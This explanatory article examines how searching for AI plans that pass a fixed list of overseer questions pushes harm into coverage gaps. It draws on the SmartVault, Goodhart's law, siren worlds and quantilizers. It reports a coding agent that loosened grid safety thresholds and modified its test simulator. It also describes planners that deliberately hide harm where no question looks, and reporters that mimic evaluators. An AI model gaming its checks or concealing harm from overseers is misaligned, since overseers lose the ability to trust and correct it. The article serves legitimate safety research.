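# Optimizing AI plans against a fixed set of overseer questions

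## What does it mean to vet an AI plan by asking questions?

Some AI systems search for a plan by generating many possible courses of action, forecasting where each would lead, and choosing the one whose forecast scores best. People who want to stay in control of such a system need a way to approve or reject a plan before it is carried out. Reading the plan may not help, because it can be too complicated for a human to understand. One proposal is for people to ask a truthful source a list of questions about the plan's consequences, and approve the plan only if the answers satisfy them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have put much work into making the source truthful. But even if every answer is true, the chosen plan can still cause harm that none of the questions cover, because the list is finite and the search considers many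 plans.

The *planner* is the AI system or search procedure that generates plans and selects among them. The *overseer* is the person or body that questions a plan and then approves or rejects it.

### The SmartVault

The best-known example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (parts that software can move), which combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so the owner has an AI system operate them.

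The system's *predictor* is a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and a second model learns to forecast their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video has the highest forecast rating. Nobody has to understand the actions, because people can judge a video by whether it ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

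The owner cares about what happens in the room, but the ratings are based only on the video. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake produces an excellent video, and so does tampering with the camera. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently sophisticated plans might get round any set of sensors, and partly because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors as a defence against one's own security system.

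Suppose a plan ends in theft and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond. The predictor's computation must contain some trace of the fake or the tampering, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In that sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, although the video doesn't show it. This is the latent knowledge in the report's title. To access it, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. For the plan with the fake, the reporter answers "No" when the overseer asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

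That one word is enough to reject the plan, even if no one understands how the theft worked. In a reply under the announcement of ARC's report, Cotra wrote that the robber may use technology no human could understand, so long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

### Two kinds of reporter

Nobody yet has a reliable way to build a reporter like that. The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, its attempts at tampering are crude, and humans who can see what happened supply the right answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly once the plans become too clever for humans to judge. Christiano and colleagues show that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

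They call the first reporter a *direct translator*. It converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a human thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories fits. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and reports that. The two reporters agree on easy cases, where the person is right. On a fake good enough to fool the person, the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes", so a search that relies on the simulator again favours plans that fool people. The problem is worse if the humans who label the training cases make mistakes, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits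 the training data better than the translator does.

From here on, we assume that the reporter is a direct translator. This makes it an *honest reporter*, meaning that it truthfully answers questions about what the planner's own model predicts a plan will do. An honest answer can still be false if the model is wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong, a referee who repeats it is honest but mistaken. The paper also proves that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and true answers coincide once an agent is capable enough and its observations suffice to settle the question. We therefore also assume that the predictor's forecasts are right. Both assumptions favor the overseer, and any failure that remains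 under them occurs even though every answer is true.

The main theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 shows that training can produce a dishonest agent even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. Every training label is right, but the engineer would miss some subtle bugs outside the training set. The theorem has three conditions. First, the feedback is the evaluator's best guess about the model's answers, so it depends on what the model does and never on its internal workings. Second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one situation outside it. Third, the training procedure is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that it could end up with any of them.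 Under these conditions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a more general name for the human simulator, instead of an honest agent. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not quantify the risk of dishonesty. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

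A procedure might avoid these conditions if it favoured honest agents over equally successful simulators, and so was not indifferent between them, or if it gave feedback on the model's internals, and so did not depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues offer no such procedure, and they simplify the problem by assuming that the model and the questioner divide the world into the same variables. A translator may at least have something to translate, since *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that found truth-related information in language models' internal activations without directly supervising them. Attempts to train honesty still have to avoid producing a simulator, though. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tries to give a model an honest second persona, takes its training data from a model that sees the hidden instructions behind each response. If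 an outside reviewer could have written the data, the trained model would most easily learn to imitate the reviewer. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### What passes, and what gets through

With an honest reporter in hand, the overseer has to decide what to ask. A *fixed list* is a set of questions that the overseer settles before the search begins and keeps the same for every plan. (An overseer could also hold a larger *question pool*, all the questions that might come up, and draw a few of them for each review.)

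Under the *pass rule*, a plan passes exactly when the overseer accepts the reporter's answer to every question on the list. Let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the questions, *a*(*q*ᵢ, *x*) the reporter's answer to *q*ᵢ about plan *x*, and *A*ᵢ the set of answers to *q*ᵢ that the overseer accepts. Then *x* passes exactly when *a*(*q*ᵢ, *x*) belongs to *A*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*. If the reporter gives the same *n* answers about two plans, the overseer must therefore pass both or reject both, even if the plans differ in other ways.

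Suppose the SmartVault's owner vets each plan by asking three questions. Is the diamond on the pedestal? Does the camera show what is really in the room? Is everyone in the building unhurt? One plan keeps robbers out by drawing so much current for the locks that the rest of the street, including a clinic, loses power. The truthful answer to all three questions is yes, so the plan passes.

The blackout is a *coverage gap*, a harm that no question on the list would reveal even if every answer were true. An *answer error* is a wrong answer to a question that the overseer did ask. If the list had included a question about the neighbours' electricity, and the reporter had wrongly said that the supply would hold, an answer error would have let the same blackout through. The clinic loses power in both cases, but a better reporter fixes only answer errors, while coverage gaps need different questions.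 Whether a harm is a coverage gap also depends on the list. The blackout is a gap in the list of three questions, but it would not be if the question about electricity were added.

Christiano and colleagues describe something very like a coverage gap in a separate argument about who should label training data. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. A human operator who wants to fool an observer considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, correctly finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and wrongly concludes that the camera hasn't been compromised.

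Christiano and colleagues intend their reporter for narrow questions, which already mean something definite to the person asking and which anyone who understood what was happening in the world could answer unambiguously. "Where is the diamond?" is one example. The broad question that might replace the whole list, "How good are the consequences of action A?", is well outside what the reporter is for, though they agree it is the natural thing to ask. Judging how good a distant future is might take concepts that humans do not have yet. Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to narrow questions may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

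### The fusion generator

An overseer's questions can miss a danger even when nobody is trying to hide it. In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), a man asks GPT-N, an imaginary later version of OpenAI's GPT language models, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask "Can this design easily be turned into a bomb?", though GPT-N would have told him that it can. Other people soon work this out, but by then the plans have spread too widely to be recalled.

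The model in this story was honest and everything it said was true, but one more question would have exposed the danger. Wentworth concludes that a system is not safe if its safety relies on a human asking the right questions. He thinks the problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for humans, where the dangers are least likely to be obvious.

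Several readers disagreed. One commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* thought the claim was too strong because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and could keep falling with AI. Another said the scenario was about misuse of a dangerous technology and had little to do with whether the AI shares human aims. That seems fair, but the distinction doesn't matter much to an overseer, who wants to know about the bomb regardless of who builds it.

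Wentworth's reply to the first commenter was about who has to remember the question. When designers deal with a safety problem, they risk getting it wrong once, at the start. When they leave it to users, that risk recurs every time someone uses the system, and eventually something goes wrong. By that reasoning, a fixed list is better than relying on the man in the garage to remember the question. Careful people can write the list once, with time to think and experts to consult, and the question about bombs is then asked of every design.

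But the man's omission was an accident. He would have been just as likely to forget the question if the generator had been harmless, and the fact that he would forget had no influence on the choice of design. The same commenter touched on this in describing the usual argument for AI that serves purely as a tool, which is that such a system does not optimize against its users. The SmartVault's planner does optimize, by comparing many plans and keeping whichever scores best. If passing the list of questions is part of the score, the list helps determine which plan the planner keeps. The list's influence grows with the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a search favours plans that score well. One measure of selection pressure is the number of candidates the search chooses from.

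The general name for this worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The law describes a tendency, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that optimizing a proxy need not always do harm. The effect depends on the measure, the options available to the search and the environment. Christiano and colleagues list Goodhart effects among the problems their work on the reporter does not address. So even if they succeeded completely and built a reporter that never gave a false answer, their work would not settle what happens when a search selects for omissions.

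## Why does searching for plans that pass push harm to where no question looks?

Even with an honest reporter, a search for plans that pass a fixed list of questions can push harm into the list's coverage gaps in three ways. The first is *resource competition*, where the things the questions cover and the things they leave out often draw on the same money, land or electricity, so a plan that does better on the covered things tends to do worse on the rest. The second is *selection*, where the search considers so many candidates that it finds a rare plan that is harmful but scores well, and keeps it for its score. The third is *concealment*, where the planner aims to cause the harm and designs the plan so that no question reveals it.

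Only concealment requires bad intent. The blackout in the SmartVault example came from resource competition, because the locks drew the current that the clinic needed. The planner did not aim to harm the clinic. No question mentioned the neighbours' electricity, so using it up did not count against the plan.

### Resource competition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this competition. A person uses a robot to change the world, and describes the state of the world by *L* numbers, *s*₁ to *s*_L, one for each attribute that the person cares about. The model makes these assumptions:

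- The person's true utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so it works like a budget. Once the budget runs out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's score depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and rises with each of those.
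- The robot changes the world gradually, staying within the budget, until the score approaches its maximum or grows without limit.

For an overseer, the *J* attributes are the ones that the questions cover. The robot is indifferent to the others.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the score ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget on an attribute that counts towards the score. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that it may not even be bad, since life at the floor might be tolerable.

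Their second theorem gives the conditions under which a robot that fully optimizes an incomplete score will bring true utility down to a given level *u* or below, however low *u* is. A low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees this for every *u* and every incomplete score if and only if, for every *u*, the set of states that satisfy the budget and are worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded, leaving the floors aside). Loosely, moving far enough from the present state in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or bad. The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches.

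A world is usually like this because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it, or ∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ divided by ∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ. The compactness condition holds if sensitivity tends to zero without ever rising as an attribute grows, if *U* and *C* are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of budget.

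### An example with a budget of 100

Suppose a planner divides a budget of 100 among 10 attributes, and the true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the ten amounts. Logarithms rise steeply near zero and then flatten, so the first few units of each attribute matter most. The questions cover eight of the attributes, and the measured score is the sum of those eight logarithms. Each attribute starts with 10 and cannot fall below 0.01. The planner then maximizes the measured score.

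| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 8 covered attributes | 10 | 12.4975 |
| Each of the 2 omitted attributes | 10 | 0.01 |
| Measured score | 18.42 | 20.20 |
| True value | 23.03 | 10.99 |

The measured score rises by about 1.8 while true value falls by about 12. Most of the damage comes late and buys very little. Cutting the two omitted attributes from 10 to 1 already yields 1.62 of the gain in score. Cutting them from 1 to 0.01 adds only 0.16, and costs 9.2 in the value of those two attributes. A floor of 0.001 would take off another 4.6, and since a logarithm has no lower limit, a low enough floor makes the loss as large as one likes. (Strictly, the model needs a utility that is defined for all real numbers. Describing each attribute by its logarithm instead of its amount puts the example in that form.)

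The even split is the best division of this budget, so the planner does damage from the first step. From a worse starting point, it would help for a while. Suppose the eight covered attributes start with 5 each and the other two with 30 each. As the planner moves budget from those two to the covered eight, true value climbs from 19.7 to 23.0 at the even split, then drops to 11.0. The measured score rises the whole way, so an overseer who watches only the score can't tell when to stop.

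Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the same pattern with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only the first two, which are easier to measure. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. Scoring any other pair of the four also ends in a loss.

### When the loss does not follow

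The trade can be harmless without diminishing returns. If true value in the example were the plain sum of the ten amounts, moving budget from two attributes to the other eight would leave it at 100. A high floor also limits the damage. With a floor of 5 instead of 0.01, the measured score would rise by 0.9 and true value would fall by only 0.4.

A third solution is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If those attributes stay fixed, and the score values the covered attributes as the person does, every gain in score is a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to do, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and probably unknown set of things. An overseer who could list those things could add questions about them instead.

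The person could also revise the score as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the score always covers the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and the person remains able to make revisions. If the robot may waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, and the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. An overseer with a fixed list of questions cannot make these revisions.

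In the model, more of a covered attribute always means a higher score, but with a list of questions, a plan gains nothing from improving an answer the overseer already accepts. The planner still has a reason to cut unprotected attributes, because it can put what it takes from them into its task. Suppose the task in the example is to maximize one attribute, and the list requires seven others to stay at 10 or more. The planner leaves those seven at 10, cuts the remaining two to 0.01 and raises the task attribute to 29.98. The overseer accepts every answer, but true value falls by 12.7.

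Another criticism is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only "subset proxies", which leave some attributes out entirely, when a score might instead respond to everything people value in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) attributes this objection to Neth. It matters less for an overseer, since a fixed list of questions with a coverage gap is a subset proxy. Mentioning every subject somewhere on the list would not be enough to guarantee safety, because Cross and colleagues identify a condition under which a score that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

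### Selection can find a rare harmful plan

Selection can do harm even where nothing competes for resources. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People value both trains going straight on at 0.9. Diverting only one train causes a delay, which they value at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train. Diverting both causes a crash, which they value at 0. Suppose the agent agrees with people about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.0. Setting the switches at random would cause a crash one time in four, while an agent that fully optimizes its own values would cause one every time.

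With 20 switches, the agent would have more than a million settings to choose from. If it misjudged only one of them and valued that one most, random choice would almost never select it, but full optimization always would. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for finite worlds in which people see some outcomes as better than others but none as perfect. In these worlds, a limit on how often the agent's values may differ from human ones rules out the worst outcome only if it allows no differences. The theorem establishes that the worst outcome is possible under any looser limit, but doesn't measure how likely it is.

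In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong named two kinds of possible future that an unrestricted search might find. One of them, the *siren world*, passes inspection while hiding terrible harm. Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligent AI confined so well that it can only propose future worlds and give honest instructions for bringing them about. It can do evil only through its choice of worlds. People inspect each proposal using all their values, measures and methods for finding out what is really going on, but these are together much simpler than an entire future. The AI therefore has plenty of room to satisfy the inspectors while filling the rest of the world with suffering.

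So far the argument has involved an evil AI concealing harm, but Armstrong then removes that AI. If it could have designed a siren world, that world is one of the possible futures, and a search through all possible futures will reach it even if nobody designed it. So a planner without bad intent can arrive at the same plan as a malicious one.

A *marketing world* ranks first because the search maximized only how good a world looks to the inspectors. It has no hidden evil in it. If inspectors judge happiness by smiles, for instance, fixing people's mouths in a smile is a more reliable way to rank highly than making them happy. An honest reporter helps here, since the overseer can ask whether the people are happy and get a truthful "No". But the top-ranked plan will still be the one with the best answers to the overseer's questions, and it may be terrible in ways the overseer didn't ask about.

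Armstrong argues that a second layer of checks becomes part of the target, because the criteria a search optimizes include everything people use to rank the results. Suppose a summary score narrows the field, an automated check screens the remaining plans, and a person briefly looks at what is left. The search then selects for plans that score well on the summary, satisfy the automated check and charm the person.

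This argument assumes that the search can respond to the extra layer. If the planner chooses a plan using only the first list, and the overseer then applies a separate check that the planner did not anticipate, the check has not influenced the choice and can catch harms that the first list missed. But if the overseer rejects plans and asks for new ones, the separate check soon helps to determine which plan passes. The same happens without resubmission if the planner can predict the check.

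### Do good plans outnumber deceptive ones?

Deceptive plans may be a small minority of the plans that pass. Compared with a good world, a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its harm. Making people happy may well be easier than keeping them miserable while making them look happy. If so, an overseer who picked one of the top contenders would probably be safe.

Armstrong raises this objection himself and answers it with marketing worlds, which are built entirely to make a good impression. An optimizing search picks the highest-ranked acceptable world, not a random one. People in a truly good world don't devote themselves to showing observers how happy they are, so a marketing world outranks it even if good worlds are far more numerous. In the discussion that followed, Armstrong imagined two superintelligences competing for a high score on a scale known to both. One looks after happy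 people whom it leaves free, and the other controls human-like puppets. The second should find it easier to get a high score because it can make its puppets do anything.

The reply depends on the search picking the highest-ranked option. If the overseer drew at random from all the worlds that pass, the objection would stand. Armstrong recommends something close to this, either picking randomly among acceptable worlds or searching through far fewer of them. Under a simple pass rule, though, all the plans that pass are tied, and the planner chooses between them according to its own objective. Even if a large majority of them are good, the planner will choose one of the others if that plan best serves its objective.

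One reader argued that the world that looks best is probably not the best world, but isn't necessarily worse than an average acceptable one. If looking good and being good were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top-ranked world would on average be as good as one picked at random. That seems right, and it means that Armstrong's conclusion holds only if looking good and being good are negatively correlated among the top-ranked worlds. Competition for resources could cause this, since effort put into appearances isn't available for anything else.

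### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. They imagine a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly, and so allows only states whose measured value is at or above a threshold. This rule is close to an overseer's pass rule.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever a measure is inexact. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing a high value of the measure selects partly for the goal and partly for noise, so the goal's value turns out lower than the measure suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, but in their simple model with normally distributed noise, selection still improves the goal on average.

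Other kinds of error can be much worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the gap's distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Their analysis assumes that the gap is independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

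Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when goal and gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the gap, the average goal keeps rising as the cutoff on the measure rises, a case they call benign. If the goal has variance 4, the gap has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, about 80% of a very high measured value comes from the goal. They also construct an example in which the gap has a heavy tail, which makes very large gaps more likely than under a bell curve, and the largest gaps tend to occur with the lowest values of the goal. In that example, the average goal falls towards its minimum as the cutoff rises. In one version, doubling an already high cutoff divides the average goal by four. Whether selection helps or hurts an overseer therefore depends partly on how badly the answers can overstate a plan. The fusion generator that anyone could turn into a bomb suggests that they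 can overstate it enormously.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a rule fitted to ordinary cases that is too simple for extreme ones. Another is a real change in conditions, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low. Resource competition is mostly extremal Goodhart. In the example with the lopsided starting budget, score and true value rose together up to the even split and then diverged. Siren and marketing worlds are also extremal cases when a search finds them by accident, because they are unusual and only hard optimization would reach them. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sudden.

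Both of these variants need only selection. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes them as over-optimization mistakes that people should be able to avoid.

In *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' marks by altering the mark sheet, without teaching them anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its designers reward it for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the system triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. If the overseer asked whether outages would fall and whether the software would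 pass, an honest reporter would answer yes to both, even though the agent's changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The coding agent has no ill will towards anyone. Marklund and colleagues emphasize that the danger in cases like this comes from competence. An agent that acted at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted, let alone cause a catastrophe.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with its own goals, and it includes concealment. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and ties its own goal to the error in that measure. When the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for large errors, and so for what the agent wanted. A malicious planner that knows the overseer's list of questions can do the same by placing its harm in a coverage gap.

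*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, repeats its author's complaint that the adversarial category seems too broad to be very useful. The author was less confident in a second worry, that this category is defined by agents while the regressional and extremal ones are defined by statistics, and has more or less come to accept that. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary can work through any of the other three variants. For the overseer, the difference is that a malicious planner looks for gaps in the questions on purpose, while an indifferent one finds them only by chance or because its task leads there. Evidence about indifferent planners may therefore be a poor guide to malicious ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens as training pushes harder on an imperfect score, says that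 adversarial strategies were probably beyond the models of its time, and that the regularities it reports might break down once models became capable of them.

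## How much search can a fixed list withstand?

How much search a fixed list can withstand depends on how rare harmful plans are among those that pass, and on how the planner chooses between passing plans. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a planner generates plans at random. One in 1,000 passes the list and is acceptable. One in a billion passes, is harmful and scores higher than any acceptable plan. The rest fail.

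If the planner generates *N* plans and keeps the highest-scoring one that passes, it keeps a harmful plan whenever at least one harmful plan passes. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^*N*.

| Plans generated | Chance that none passes | Chance that the planner keeps a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | almost zero | 1 in 1,000 |
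| 1 billion | almost zero | 63% |

A planner that stops at the first plan to pass is much safer. Among plans that pass, acceptable ones outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so the chance of choosing a harmful plan stays near 1 in a million, however long the search is allowed to run. On average, the planner looks at about 1,000 plans before it stops.

Searching fewer plans generally means settling for a worse one. Suppose the quality of acceptable plans follows a bell curve. The first one to pass is average. A search of 10,000 plans finds about ten acceptable ones, and the best of ten is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average. A search of a billion finds about a million, and the best of those is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Searching 100,000 times as many plans therefore roughly triples the gain in quality, but makes a harmful choice about 63,000 times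 as likely.

Stuart Armstrong, who described siren worlds, discussed the same trade-off with far smaller rates. He suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² possible worlds at random if one in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. The larger search should find about 100 acceptable worlds, with about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of finding a dangerous one. When a reader proposed taking the first acceptable world instead, Armstrong agreed that this was better.

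A real overseer doesn't know these rates. If harmful plans that pass were one in a million instead of one in a billion, the best of 10,000 plans would be harmful about 1% of the time, and the first plan to pass about one time in 1,000. Sampling is little help with harms this rare. If investigators studied 10,000 passing plans in depth and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 passing plans are harmful. A search of a billion plans could still include about 300 harmful plans that pass.

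### Measuring selection pressure

Counting candidates works for a planner that draws plans at random, but most planners start from promising plans and improve them, which can take them much further with the same number of tries. A more general measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the search chooses a plan and the probability that the generator produces it without any selection, averaged over the plans the search chooses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

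The usual formula for the amount of search in taking the best of *N* random candidates is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. It gives about 5.9 nats for *N* = 1,000, 8.2 for 10,000 and 19.7 for a billion.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, from a half to one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for *N* = 1,000 and keeps rising as *N* grows. The formula is nearly exact when *N* draws are unlikely to produce the same output twice. For *N* = 1,000, each output must be much rarer than one in a million, which is plausible for long, detailed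 plans.

In the example, taking the first plan that passes makes every passing plan 1,000 times as likely as before. The divergence is therefore ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, no matter how many plans the planner could have generated.

The number of nats doesn't determine the risk, though. Taking the best of 1,000 plans uses at most 5.9 nats and leads to a harmful plan about one time in a million. A planner that deliberately looked for harmful plans could choose one about 31% of the time without exceeding 5.9 nats. The divergence is an average of logarithms, so it can stay modest even if a search makes a few plans hundreds of millions of times as likely, as long as the odds of the others change only slightly.

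### Heavy and light tails

In the example, high scores were dangerous because the few harmful plans scored highest. More generally, El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the outcome of hard selection depends on how common very large errors are. Let *V* be a plan's true value and *X* the error, the amount by which the score overstates that value, so that the score is *V* + *X*. Strictly, an error has a heavy tail if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A bell curve has a light tail.

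Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the planner chooses at random among plans that score at least *t*, the average true value of the chosen plan is about 5 when *t* is 10 and about 50 when *t* is 100. Raising the threshold keeps increasing the average true value, even though about half of a high score is error.

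Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1. Plans that score at least 10 then have an average true value of about 0.3, and those that score at least 100 average 0.03. An error above 100 happens once in a million plans, while a true value anywhere near 100 practically never happens, so almost every plan that scores at least 100 is an ordinary plan with a huge error.

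Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and true value are independent and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the average true value of plans above the threshold returns to that of unselected plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

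Their main subject is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a language model to score well with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model that stays close to the original will not exploit errors in the ratings. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. For the error above, raising the probability of errors larger than a million to 1 in 10,000 increases the average error by about 150, with a divergence of only about 0.003 nats.

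They also looked for heavy tails in practice by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two openly available reward models, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters. The tails were mostly light, though random text gave an ambiguous result on the larger model. They then searched for texts that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and neither model was a list of questions about a plan.

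The assumption that errors are independent of true values is a bigger problem for an overseer. In the SmartVault example, the list overstates the value of the plan that blacks out the clinic by exactly the harm the blackout does. A worse omitted harm produces a larger error, so large errors go with low true values. The example by Majka and El-Mhamdi in which selection drives the goal towards its minimum is closer to this case than any example with independent errors.

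Even errors with light tails can make hard selection useless if they depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for middling ones. As the selection threshold rises, almost every plan above it is a middling one whose score is too high by chance. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, yet other researchers saw true performance fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains the fall.

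One suggested remedy is to cap the score so that no error can push it to extremes. A list of questions with a pass rule already does this, since no plan can do better than pass. But a plan that passes can still do any amount of harm, because the cap limits only its score.

### Three ways to search less

The simplest way to limit a search is to take the first acceptable plan. This relies on candidates arriving in roughly random order. If the planner generates the plans it rates highest first, the first acceptable plan may also be the best by the planner's own standards. Later critics of Turner's argument, discussed below, made a similar point about planners that consider only two or three plans. Considering so few plans is no protection in itself, because the risk depends on how the planner came up with them.

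A second approach is to search only a small set of realistic options. Armstrong imagines 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already regard as important, such as which stocks to buy or which charities to support. These allow 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. If these were random draws from the population in the example, the best-scoring one would be harmful about 3% of the time. Armstrong expects them to be better than random draws, because people chose the decisions for their relevance and each option is something people might really do. He adds the crucial condition that no option is itself an AI that optimizes for passing inspection. The planner can only combine ideas that people have already had, so it could not propose an unfamiliar design for a fusion generator.

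The third is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of possible actions, each with a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by base probability. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

The guarantee holds because cutting the distribution down to its top tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. If an action's hidden cost is never negative, the expected cost is then at most ten times that of the base distribution. For the top fraction *q*, the factor is 1/*q*, or 100 for the top 1%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep the cost low in this sense. Unlike a limit in nats,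 this limit applies to each action's probability, so a rare disaster can become at most 1/*q* times as likely.

If plans are scored only as pass or fail, a planner that takes the first plan to pass in the running example is in effect a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. The bound is then 1,000 times one in a billion, or one in a million, as found earlier.

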